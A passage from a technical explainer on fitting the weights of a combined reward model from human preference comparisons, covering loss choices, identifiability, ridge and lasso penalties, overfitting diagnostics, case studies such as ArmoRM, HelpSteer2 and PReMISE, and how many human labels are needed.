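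Despite the low R², the weights for this question are the cleanest of the four sets. They are all exactly 1.00 or 2.00, and they add up to the maximum score of 9. The regression formula has no constant, so it predicts a score of zero for any answer that meets no criteria, whatever the weights are. The 13 answers that meet no criteria therefore don't affect the weights, but the prediction for each is off by 9 points. Together they add as much squared error as 1,053 answers that are each off by one point. A low R² means that the formula predicts the scores badly, but the weights can still be right.

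Fits to judgments of chatbot responses won't usually be this close. The assistants had mostly calculated their scores from a fixed number of points per criterion, and the signals were their own marks on those criteria rather than a grader's. When a language model marked the criteria instead, it agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of decisions, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples.

### Easy pairs and wrong labels

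Logistic regression, least squares and the hinge loss that OpenAI used differ in how strongly each comparison influences the weights. The table shows how strongly a comparison pushes the weights towards a larger lead for the response labelled better. The least-squares figures assume that people rated the two responses one point apart.

| Current lead | Hinge loss | Logistic regression | Least squares |
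|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 5 |

With the hinge loss, an easy pair stops affecting the weights once its lead reaches 1. Logistic regression always pushes the lead higher, but the effect soon becomes negligible. Least squares pushes the lead lower if it exceeds the difference in ratings. If the ratings differ by 1, a lead of 4 is three points too large and counts as an error, even though the order is correct. That is reasonable for real ratings, because a far better response should have a far better rating. It makes less sense if the developer has only comparisons and codes each one as a difference of 1.

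The bottom row could be a labeling mistake, where someone clicked on the worse response. With logistic regression, it pulls on the weights about twice as hard as a toss-up and never much harder. With the hinge loss, the pull stays at 1. With least squares, the pull grows with the size of the error, so a rater who reads the scale backwards on a few responses can shift the weights noticeably.

The choice of loss also changes the result in the refusal example. Two comparisons pulled the judgmental-language weight in opposite directions, and under the hinge loss they cancelled out. Under the logistic loss, the comparison of the judgmental refusal with the harmful answer has the stronger pull, 0.42 against 0.34, because its lead is smaller. The first step would therefore slightly weaken the penalty on judgmental language.

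### What the judgments cannot determine

Statisticians call a weight identified if enough data of the same kind would determine its value. Rankings alone never identify the overall scale of the weights, so one weight in the refusal example could stay at 1.

Logistic regression gives the weights a definite scale, which depends on how consistent people's choices are. Suppose two responses differ only in whether they pass a check, and people prefer the one that passes in 30 of 40 comparisons. The fitted weight is ln(30/10), or about 1.10. If they prefer it in 39 of 40, the weight is ln(39/1), or about 3.66. If two groups of annotators have the same priorities but one is more careless, the weights fitted to their judgments will differ in size.

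Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where they used a language model to rank documents for search queries. A judge may be more decisive about one query than another, and the factor needed to put the scores on a common scale varied about threefold between queries. *JudgeProfile* (2026) divides each judge's weights by their average absolute size before comparing weights between judges.

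Setting the reward model's weight to 1, as OpenAI did, fixes the scale of the weights. A developer can do this after the fit by dividing all the weights by the reward model's. Fitted weights of 0.5, −0.6 and −2 would become 1, −1.2 and −4, and every ranking would stay the same. This division fails if the reward model's fitted weight is negative, and it is unstable if that weight is close to zero.

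Fixing the reward model's weight at 1 during the fit is not quite the same, because in logistic regression this assumes that a one-point lead on the reward model, all else equal, means a 73% chance of being preferred. If a one-point lead actually means much more or less than that, the wrong assumption distorts the other weights. Fitting a multiplier on the whole combined reward along with the other weights avoids this. The developer then leaves the multiplier out when using the reward.

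Anything that is the same for both responses in a pair also drops out. This is harmless for a signal that describes only the prompt, such as its topic, but more serious for one that could differ between responses and never does in the gold set. If no comparison has disallowed content in just one of the two responses, a weight of −100 on disallowed content fits the data exactly as well as 0 or +100. Software with a penalty on large weights will report 0, which looks like a finding that disallowed content doesn't matter. Before fitting, a developer should count, for each signal, the comparisons in which the two responses differ.

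When two signals always move together, the fit can determine only their combined effect. For example, if two identical graders have a total weight of −2, the fit could assign them −1 and −1, or +3 and −5. The problem is milder when signals only partly overlap, but small changes in the data can still shift weight from one to the other.

*JudgeProfile* shows how much a signal's weight depends on the other signals in the fit and on who measures them. It uses 87 attributes of the responses to predict the verdicts of 19 language models acting as judges. Harmfulness had an average weight of −5.71 when the fit used each judge's own readings of the attributes, and −2.54 when it used the majority reading of all 19 models to predict the same verdicts.

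### Constraints and penalties

A developer who knows something about the weights in advance can use that knowledge to constrain the fit. The simplest constraint restricts each weight's sign, with wⱼ ≥ 0 for every signal that should count in a response's favour and wⱼ ≤ 0 for every fault. In the four-comparison example, a developer who doesn't want to penalise length could require its weight to be at least zero. The fit would then set it to exactly zero, and the weight on correctness would fall from 1.35 to about 1.05. Sign constraints also prevent the fit from giving overlapping graders opposing weights, such as +3 and −5.

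Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one makes them easy to read as shares. It also fixes their scale, so a logistic fit again needs the free multiplier to reflect how predictable people's choices are.

A penalty discourages large weights without forbidding them. The fit minimises the average loss plus one of these terms:

- Ridge: λ Σ wⱼ²
- Lasso: λ Σ |wⱼ|
- Ridge towards a reference: λ Σ (wⱼ − vⱼ)², where the v's could be equal weights or last year's weights

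The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is mainly meant to limit overfitting but also keeps the weights finite. If people prefer the response that passes a check in 40 of 40 comparisons, a larger weight always makes their choices more probable, so logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best weight. The same would happen in the four-comparison example without D. The table shows the weight on a single check, fitted alone with λ = 0.05.

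| Passing response preferred in | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 of 40 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 40 of 40 | no finite value | 1.63 | 2.94 |

Ridge shrinks every weight but doesn't set any to zero. Lasso removes the weak signal, so its grader no longer has to be run. With two near-identical graders, ridge tends to divide the weight between them, while lasso may keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily. Go and colleagues, who wanted to keep only the most important signals, chose their penalty by five-fold cross-validation, the same five-way split that Liang and colleagues used for their shop texts. Sahoo and colleagues also used cross-validation, with a ridge penalty.

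The main reason to standardise signals is that penalties depend on their units. Without a penalty, the fitted weights rescale to offset any change of units. In the four-comparison example, a ridge penalty in the original units would apply to a squared weight of about 29 for correctness and about 0.00002 for length. It would shrink the correctness weight heavily and leave the length weight almost unchanged, only because correctness is a probability and length is a word count.

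### Rules that a sum cannot express

A weighted sum adds the same amount whenever a response meets a given criterion, but some rules don't work that way. Suppose a response is acceptable only if it passes two safety checks. Passing the second check should then matter only if the response has also passed the first, but a weighted sum adds w₂ either way. The sum can still rank fully acceptable responses highest, but it gives partial credit to a response that passes only one check, and a high enough score on other criteria can outweigh either failure.

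An interaction term, which multiplies two signals, solves this:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁₂s₁s₂

If w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₁₂ is 1, a response scores above zero only if it passes both checks. The formula is still linear in the weights, so the same regression can fit it. But twenty signals form 190 pairs, far too many to fit with a small gold set unless the developer chooses a few in advance. OpenAI did something similar when it multiplied proposition probabilities to get its five class signals.

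A cut-off can also turn a penalty into a veto. Autorubric divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. In one of its demonstrations, an essay on the Industrial Revolution can earn 80 points for positive criteria and lose 15 for errors. An otherwise complete essay with errors scores 65/80, or 0.81. If the deduction were 80, every essay with errors would score 0. A nearly perfect essay with one mistake would then score the same as nonsense, so a policy that produced only flawed essays would get no guidance on how to improve.

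Additive models fit a separate curve to each signal instead of a straight line: R = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₙ(sₙ). This suits a signal like length, where more is better up to a point and worse beyond it. An additive model can't express a rule that depends on two signals jointly. A small neural network can, but it has many more parameters. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared the two in an experiment with simulated ratings, and they did about equally well.

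### Weights that depend on the person or the prompt

A single set of weights assumes that everyone has the same priorities. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, dropped that assumption in a system for rating conversations with an IT help assistant. They put nine questions about each conversation to GPT-3.5, including one about overall satisfaction, and fed the probabilities of its answers into a small neural network. Each layer of the network adds two sets of weights, a shared set W and a personal set Wᵃ for judge a:

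z = σ((W + Wᵃ)[1; x])

Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict people's answers to all nine questions, then fine-tuned it to predict overall satisfaction. The training data consisted of 741 annotations by 24 professional annotators, covering 250 synthetic conversations. On held-out synthetic conversations, the network's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.40 on a scale from 1 to 4, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with people's scores. GPT-3.5's own answer to the satisfaction question had an error of 0.86, slightly worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average.

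These figures for error and correlation are hard to reconcile. If both cover the same pooled scores, a correlation of 0.40 implies an error of at least about 0.75. Perhaps Hashemi and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each judge and then averaged the results. In that case, much of the fall in error could come from learning how generous each judge is. That would help to predict scores but not to choose between two responses, because a generous judge gives both higher scores.

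The personal weights probably contributed more. On 223 real conversations, removing them cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.20 and raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60. The quality of the signals mattered even more. When the network also received each person's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The experiments didn't include a plain weighted sum of the nine signals, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

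Later work on matching language-model judges to people has often used simpler statistics. Sahoo and colleagues convert a judge's written explanation into a vector and run a regression on the vector and the judge's score. A weight of 1 on the score and 0 on the rest would reproduce the original judge, so in principle the fit never has to be worse than that judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hidden human score for each response and models the language model's departures from it as a linear function of measured properties. It handles both ratings and comparisons. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) leaves the judge model unchanged, requires it to cite evidence from the text and then adjusts its scores to the scale that human raters use. Agreement with human scores improved in most of its tests.

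ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, varies the weights by prompt instead of by person. Its first stage predicts 19 scores for a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Safety can therefore have a large weight for a prompt likely to draw harmful answers and a small one for a request for help with mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on human and synthetic comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a trainable multiplier that started at 100.

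The non-negative weights caused a problem. Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the response, and a sum with no negative weights can't subtract that tendency. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected each score before weighting it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues don't report how the same 19 scores perform with one fixed set of weights, so it's unclear how much the gate contributes. The test also doesn't measure how a policy trained on ArmoRM's scores behaves.

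*PrefMoE* (2026) extends the idea of a gate from scoring text to scoring sequences of actions. Its gate blends several learned reward components to handle annotators who apply different criteria.

A small gold set has too little data to train a gate like ArmoRM's, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and roughly six million parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on ten preference datasets. A developer with a few hundred comparisons could instead sort prompts into a few types and fit separate weights for each. OpenAI fitted three such sets of weights, for hard refusals, soft refusals and compliance, with only 61 weights in total.

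## Why do fitted weights overfit, and how is it detected?

Twenty weights can fit a lot of noise. Suppose a developer scores 100 comparisons with 20 signals unrelated to quality and chooses the preferred response in each by coin toss. Logistic regression will still find weights that agree with about 69 of the 100 tosses, but those weights will be right only half the time on new comparisons. With 500 comparisons, agreement on the fitted comparisons drops to about 58%.

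Real signals contain information, so a fit to them captures both genuine patterns and this kind of noise. So some weights may be badly wrong even when overall agreement is good.

### How precise is a fitted weight?

A weight's standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. In logistic regression, each comparison adds p(1 − p)d² of information about a weight, where d is the difference between the two responses on that signal and p is the predicted probability of the choice. If the signals predict choices only weakly, p is close to 0.5 and p(1 − p) is about 1/4. If the developer has also divided the differences by their spread, d² averages 1. The total information from n comparisons is then n/4, and the standard error is one over its square root:

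standard error ≈ 2/√n

The standard error is 0.20 with 100 comparisons and 0.09 with 500. A weight of 0.2 means that a typical lead on the signal raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.2 runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true weight could be positive or negative. If all 20 signals were useless, on average one of their estimated weights would still be more than two standard errors from zero.

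The textbook formula understates the standard error when there are few comparisons per weight. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated fits with 4,000 observations and 800 variables, or five observations per weight. The true weights would have predicted roughly 80% of the outcomes. In the units used here, the formula gave a standard error of 2.66/√n, but the actual standard error was 4.75/√n. The fitted weights were also too large, by about 50% in one simulation, and a standard test at the 5% level flagged variables with no effect 10.8% of the time.

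A gold set of 100 comparisons with 20 signals has the same ratio. If its signals are as strong as those in the simulation, the standard error is closer to 0.48 than to 0.20. A ridge penalty reduces both the variation and the inflation.

### Similar signals swap weights

When the differences between responses on two signals have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is multiplied by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 2.3 when r is 0.9. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness in human ratings collected at NVIDIA. If the differences between responses are equally correlated, the factor is about 3.

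Suppose two graders score judgmental language, with scores reversed so that higher is better. Their scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the right weight for each is 0.3. With 100 comparisons, each fitted weight has a standard error of about 0.46 and roughly a one-in-four chance of being negative. About half of all gold sets of this size would give at least one grader a weight with the wrong sign.

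The errors nearly cancel, though, because the data determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference. The standard error is 0.21 for the sum and 0.89 for the difference.

This is why agreement with people barely changes. If the fit gives weights of 0.8 and −0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.3, and the differences follow a bell curve, the two sets of weights order about 12% of pairs differently. Agreement falls only from 61.1% to 60.3%, because nearly all of those pairs are close calls, where people's choices are hard to predict anyway.

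A developer who wants only to rank responses like those in the gold set can often tolerate unstable weights. How the weight is divided between the two graders matters when they disagree. If a response raises only the second grader's score, the fitted weights lower its reward when the right weights would raise it. Averaging the two graders into one signal before the fit avoids this problem and loses little if they measure the same thing.

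### When the gold set has no mistakes

When some set of weights orders every comparison the way people did, which statisticians call perfect separation, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite best weight. In the four-comparison example without D, with the weight on length at zero, raising the weight on correctness from 1 to 2 lowers the average loss from 0.25 to 0.09, and raising it to 10 lowers the loss to 0.00003.

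A combination of signals can separate the data even when no single signal does. With 20 signals and 40 coin tosses, there is an even chance that some set of weights reproduces every toss. With 60 tosses, the chance is below 1%. Real preferences are easier to separate than coin tosses. Candès and Sur (2018) proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that, for large samples with normally distributed signals, a finite best fit goes from almost always existing to almost never existing at a sharp boundary, which depends on the number of weights per observation and the strength of the effects.

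Software may not report separation. It stops after a certain number of steps and prints the weights it has reached. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, a simulation study from medical statistics, describes these weights as rather arbitrary and dependent on the program's settings. It also found that checking for convergence often failed to detect separation. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends looking for an extremely large standard error and mentions linear programming as a more formal test.

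Infinite weights don't necessarily ruin a ranking, because only the ratios between weights affect the order. But if the developer has fixed the reward model's weight at 1, as OpenAI did, the other weights grow until the reward model's score has almost no effect. OpenAI's synthetic comparisons were close to separable, but under its hinge loss a comparison stops affecting the weights once the preferred response scores at least 1 higher than the other.

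With logistic regression, a penalty keeps the weights finite. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* explains that Firth's correction, a common choice in medical statistics, always gives finite estimates. Another option is to collect more comparisons until someone's choice breaks the pattern that makes the weights infinite, but in the simulations in *Bring More Data!*, this was less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data.

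### Noisy labels and repeated prompts

Because people make mistakes, a gold set is rarely perfectly ordered. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to choose the better response in each HelpSteer2 pair and rate it from "slightly better" to "much better". The annotators' raw agreement was 0.489 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 22% of the pairs, the ratings averaged to no preference.

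Random labeling mistakes shrink the fitted weights without making them more precise. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a weak effect appears at about 60% of its true size, while its standard error stays the same. The mistakes also lower measured agreement. A combined reward that orders 90% of pairs correctly would match only 74% of such labels, so a modest score may be due more to label errors than to poor weights.

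Wang and colleagues discarded outlying verdicts, pairs with widely spread verdicts and pairs with no overall preference, which raised kappa to 0.878. Filtering gives a cleaner fit, but applying the same filter to the held-out comparisons also makes the test easier, because it removes the hard cases. Agreement is worth reporting both before and after filtering.

Held-out data can't reveal a bias that all the annotators share, since the test labels have the same bias. If everyone slightly favours longer answers, a positive weight on length will look correct in every fold.

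Several comparisons from one prompt contain less information than the same number from different prompts. If a person ranks four responses, the ranking yields six comparisons, but each response appears in three of them, so one badly scored response can distort three comparisons. For 100 such prompts, the formula with n = 600 gives a standard error of 0.08. If each prompt's six comparisons were exact copies of one another, the correct standard error would be 0.20. The true value is usually between the two.

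These comparisons must also stay in the same fold. Otherwise the developer may fit the weights on "response 1 is better than response 2" and "response 2 is better than response 3", then test them on "response 1 is better than response 3". The lead in the third comparison is the sum of the leads in the other two, so weights that get those two right must also get the third right.

### Overfitting by the researcher

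A developer can overfit without estimating any weights, by making decisions after looking at the labels. Suppose someone tries ten versions of a grader's instructions on the same 200 comparisons and keeps the one with the highest agreement. With agreement around 70%, chance moves each result by about 3 points. If the ten versions were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would look about 5 points better than it is. Versions of one grader make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it grows with each version tried.

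Choosing signals is riskier because there are often many candidates. A developer might start with 500 criteria, keep the 20 that best match the gold set, and then run cross-validation on those 20. The developer has already used the held-out comparisons in each fold to pick the criteria, so even random labels could produce agreement well above 50%. The same problem arises, usually on a smaller scale, when someone chooses a penalty using the same data they report results on, as OpenAI did with its weight decay.

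HelpSteer2 (2024) chose its weights on a benchmark. NVIDIA's reward models predicted five ratings for each response, and the response's score was a weighted sum of these ratings.

| Attribute | Weight, 70-billion-parameter model | Weight, 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 |

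(The paper prints the larger model's weight on helpfulness as "0, 3", almost certainly a typo for 0.3.)

Wang and colleagues say that these weights came from "a search for optimal weights", but don't say there what data they used for the search. When they use the smaller model's first three weights for training, they explain that these best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. They also report the models' scores, 88.8% and 92.0%, on RewardBench, so they seem to have tuned the weights on the same benchmark they used to test the models.

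Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that a grid search on the benchmark dataset "risks data leakage", apparently referring to HelpSteer2 and its predecessor. They add that weights from such methods often generalise poorly to new datasets.

The objection is fair, but the effect was probably small, because five weights can't fit much noise in 2,985 comparisons. The search more likely gained an advantage by adapting the weights to RewardBench's particular mix of chat, safety and reasoning, to which competing models may not have been tuned. The larger model led ArmoRM, the next best on the list, by only 1.2 points, so even a small advantage could affect the ranking.

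The table may also contain an example of swapped weights. Helpfulness has less than half the weight in the larger model that it has in the smaller one, while correctness has nearly the same weight in both. These ratings are so closely related that many different splits would perform almost equally well, although the weights could also differ because the two models predict the ratings differently. In the follow-up work, Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model, which needed no weights, scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for the five-rating model.

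### Four checks

Nested cross-validation tests the whole procedure, including the choices that a developer makes along the way. It has an outer loop for testing and an inner loop for choosing:

1. Divide the prompts, rather than the comparisons, into five folds.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. Divide the prompts in the other four folds again, and use these inner folds to choose the signals and the penalty.
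4. Refit the weights on all four folds with those choices. Any means and standard deviations for standardising must come from these folds too.
5. Measure agreement on the fold set aside.
6. Repeat until each fold has been the test, then average the results.

Each round may choose different signals and a different penalty, so the average across rounds describes how well the procedure works on new prompts. The developer gets the final weights by running the procedure once more on the data from all rounds. Rewriting a grader's instructions by hand is hard to repeat in every round, so that step needs separate labels that are not used for fitting or testing.

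The bootstrap shows how much the weights would change with a different gold set of the same size:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the comparisons that belong to each drawn prompt, and repeat the entire fit. If the fit involves cross-validation, copies of a prompt must stay together.
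3. Put the weights on a common scale, for example by dividing them by their average absolute size.
4. Do this about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each weight.

Recording the rankings from each refit also helps. If a weight ranges from −0.5 to 1.1 but the refitted rewards order 95% of a fixed set of pairs the same way, weight is probably shifting between correlated signals. If the order changes too, the gold set is too small for the number of signals. The developer should also count the resamples with perfect separation, because the weights from those resamples depend mostly on the penalty or the software.

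An interval for agreement takes less work to compute. Cross-validation has already marked each held-out comparison as right or wrong, so the developer can resample the prompts and average those marks again without refitting the weights. This interval accounts for chance in which comparisons were tested, but not for variation in the weights.

A permuted-label control checks whether information about the test labels is leaking into the fit. For each prompt, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse all its labels, then runs the complete procedure on the new labels. Over a few hundred repetitions, held-out agreement should average 50%. If it averages 55%, there is a leak, perhaps because someone chose the signals before making the folds. The control misses leaks from steps that it doesn't repeat, such as earlier tuning of a grader on the true labels.

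The last check compares the fitted weights with equal weights on the same held-out comparisons. To use equal weights, the developer has to decide in advance which signals count in a response's favour and which count against it. Suppose there are 500 comparisons from different prompts, and the fitted and equal-weight rewards give the same answer on 440. On the other 60, the fitted weights are right 36 times and equal weights 24 times. The fitted weights lead by 12 comparisons, or 2.4 points, with a standard error of √60/500, about 1.5 points, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Treating the two results as separate tests would give a standard error of nearly 3 points, because it ignores how often the two rewards agree.

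### PReMISE as a worked example

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested how well different lists of criteria explain people's preferences. For each of four preference datasets, they used 1,000 comparisons for training and held out another 250. A language model scored both responses from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and a logistic regression with a ridge penalty predicted the preferred response from the differences in scores. They used five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty with a second cross-validation inside each fold.

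PReMISE also generates its own criteria. A language model reads pairs of responses and proposes between 5 and 15 criteria for each pair. A program then merges similar criteria, drops those with little support in the data and selects 20 from the rest. On UltraFeedback, 711 criteria remained after merging, and the final 20 came from the 40 with the most support. Another version keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher. The table compares both versions with AgentEval, an earlier method that derives four criteria from a description of the task. The figures are average accuracies on the held-out folds.

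| Dataset | AgentEval, 4 criteria | PReMISE, 20 criteria | PReMISE, 20 criteria selected by preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59.5% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Arena-Expert-5K | 60.7% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 66.1% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Published average | 66.5% | 66.5% | 68.5% |

UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model rather than people, raises the averages considerably. On the other three datasets, the accuracies average about 62%, 62% and 64%.

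Four criteria did as well as 20. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that overfitting lowers accuracy by about one point when 20 weights are fitted to this much data, so the 16 extra criteria seem to have raised accuracy by little more than overfitting lowered it. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so most differences within a row are hard to interpret.

The published averages should also be read with care, because Roy and colleagues weight each dataset by its number of criteria. This doesn't affect the three methods in the table, which use the same number of criteria on every dataset. But it explains why another method, CritiQ, has the highest average, at 69.5%. CritiQ used nine criteria on UltraFeedback, where its accuracy was high, and only one on HH-RLHF, where its accuracy was 53.9%. Its unweighted average would be 65.5%.

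Part of the gain from selecting criteria by preference could come from data leakage. The selection used the human choices in the 1,000 comparisons from which PReMISE generated its criteria, and it is unclear from the paper whether the regression used the same 1,000. If it did, the choices in the test folds had already influenced which criteria were selected. Some of the gain is probably real, because selection also improved accuracy by 2.8 points (bootstrap interval 2.0 to 3.6) in a separate experiment with up to 3,000 new comparisons per dataset. In that experiment, a language model read the criteria and picked the better response itself, without fitted weights.

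The protocol includes nested cross-validation but not the other three checks for the fitted weights, and its description doesn't mention grouping by prompt. Intervals for the weights would have been especially useful. Roy and colleagues measure how evenly the absolute weights are spread over the criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpret a high value as a sign that many criteria carry information. The 20 PReMISE criteria score 0.919. But pure noise would produce a similar score, since 20 weights drawn at random from a bell curve around zero would average about 0.91.

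## How many human judgments are needed?

A few hundred comparisons from different prompts can be enough to fit 20 weights, if people's choices are fairly predictable. Showing that the fitted weights beat an alternative by a few points often takes more labels than fitting them. To improve the graders, a developer also needs yes-or-no answers about single responses rather than comparisons.

### Labels for improving the graders

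The number of responses to label depends mostly on how rare the graded property is. If 7% of responses contain disallowed content, as seems likely for OpenAI's gold set, 518 responses include about 36 violations. If a grader catches 90% of violations, an estimate of that rate from those 36 would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 100 responses and seven violations, the standard error would be 11 points.

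Labelling responses that look like violations finds more actual violations for the same work. About 100 responses with the violation and 100 without it bring the standard error down to 3 percentage points for each group. Using labels this way can be better than using them to fit the weights more precisely, since OpenAI's ranking errors fell steeply as its graders improved.

### Labels for fitting the weights

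Weights estimated from a sample predict new choices a little worse than the best possible weights would. For logistic regression without a penalty, the expected increase in log-loss, the quantity that the fit minimises, is about

d / (2n)

for d weights and n independent comparisons. The formula is a large-sample approximation. Near its minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl. Where the bowl is steep, an error in the weights costs more, but the data also determine the weights more precisely there. The two effects cancel, so each weight adds 1/(2n) whatever its signal measures.

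Whether that is a lot depends on how much a good fit can gain. A predictor that gives every choice a probability of 50% has a log-loss of 0.69. One that is right 80% of the time, and always gives its prediction a probability of 80%, has a log-loss of 0.50, so the total gain is about 0.19.

| Comparisons | Log-loss added by fitting 20 weights | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 52% |
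| 200 | 0.05 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5% |

The top row is too optimistic. At its ratio of five comparisons per weight, the errors that Sur and Candès found imply an added log-loss of about 0.24, which cancels nearly all of the gain available in their simulation. The ranking is affected much less, with agreement falling from about 79% to 73%, because most of the added loss comes from overconfident probabilities. A ridge penalty partly corrects this overconfidence.

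The same error also does more harm when people's choices are less predictable. If even the best weights agree with people only 65% of the time, the total gain is about 0.05, and fitting 20 weights to 500 comparisons loses nearly half of it.

Reducing the number of weights helps as much as collecting more comparisons. By the formula, fitting five weights to 125 comparisons loses no more than fitting 20 weights to 500. The five-weight reward can still be worse if it leaves out something people care about.

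Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of known signals. With high probability, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times √(d/n), plus a small term that depends on the desired confidence, where d is the number of signals and n is the number of comparisons. They measure the error by how much it changes the differences in reward between responses like those in the data. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit on the error. The summary of the theorem doesn't give the constant's value, so a developer can't use it to choose between 200 comparisons and 2,000.

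More comparisons may not help if they are of the wrong kind. Suppose a program uses the fitted weights to pick the highest-scoring response to each prompt. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues can construct a case where its picks fall short of the best responses by at least 0.1 on average. Responses of a kind that the comparisons rarely include have uncertain scores, and picking the highest score favours those whose scores happen to be too high. Scoring these responses more cautiously restores the √(d/n) rate, but only if the data cover good responses well enough.

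### The rule of ten

Medical statisticians disagree about a similar rule, which requires ten "events" per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines events per variable as the size of the smaller outcome group divided by the number of estimated parameters. If the developer lists the two responses in each comparison in random order, the first one wins about half the time. The rule then requires about 20 comparisons per weight, or 400 for 20 weights.

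Three well-known simulation studies reached different conclusions about the rule. One supported it, one found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and one found substantial problems even above ten. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* tested the rule again in 465 scenarios, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each. It attributes much of the disagreement to perfect separation. The earlier studies had detected and removed separated datasets in different ways, and even a few such datasets can dominate the averages.

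In its simulations with two variables, the fitted weights were too large by 8.4% on average at 6 to 10 events per variable, and by 2.9% at 20 to 30. Firth's correction reduced the average bias to below 0.5%. The problems also depended on the total sample size and the strength of the effects, and the study concludes that the evidence for any such rule is weak. Its main scenarios had at most four variables, so they are a poor guide to a fit with 20 signals.

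*Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2018), a later study, examined how well fitted models predict new cases, which is closer to what a combined reward needs than unbiased weights are. By the d/(2n) formula, fitting 20 weights to 400 comparisons raises log-loss by 0.025, about an eighth of the gain in the 80% example. Ten events per variable is therefore a reasonable starting point here, though it doesn't guarantee a good fit.

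### Why 300 synthetic prompts don't settle the question

OpenAI needed roughly 300 prompts per category for a low ranking error. If every category followed the hard-refusal pattern of five comparisons per prompt, that is about 1,500 comparisons per category. A developer who collects one human comparison for each of 300 prompts has far less data.

The synthetic comparisons also had very little noise. If a response that passes a certain check always ranks higher, all else equal, one comparison is enough to determine the sign of the check's weight. But if people prefer the passing response only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 comparisons to have a 95% chance that most of them favor it.

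The synthetic responses were also designed to differ widely in quality, so many sets of weights could rank them correctly. Human comparisons often involve two decent answers, whose order depends on the exact weight given to each signal.

### Labels for testing

If the true agreement is p, agreement measured on n independent comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 80%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 comparisons, 2 with 400 and 1 with 1,600. Measured agreement of 80% on 100 comparisons is therefore compatible with a true value from about 72% to 88%.

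When the developer tests two sets of weights on the same comparisons, the standard error of the gap in accuracy between them is about √(q/n), where n is the number of comparisons and q is the share on which the two rewards differ. If q is 10% and n is about 440, a gap of 3 points is two standard errors from zero. Separate test sets would need about 1,400 comparisons each.

Even with 440 comparisons, a true gap of 3 points would pass that threshold only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 870 comparisons. If both rewards score all the pairs first, people need to judge only the 87 or so on which the rewards differ. Those labels are enough to estimate the gap between the two rewards, but not how often either one agrees with people overall.

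Checking for rare failures requires a separate, larger test. If the combined reward ranks a response without a violation above one with a violation in all n comparisons, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 such comparisons with no mistakes.

### Learning curves from human labels

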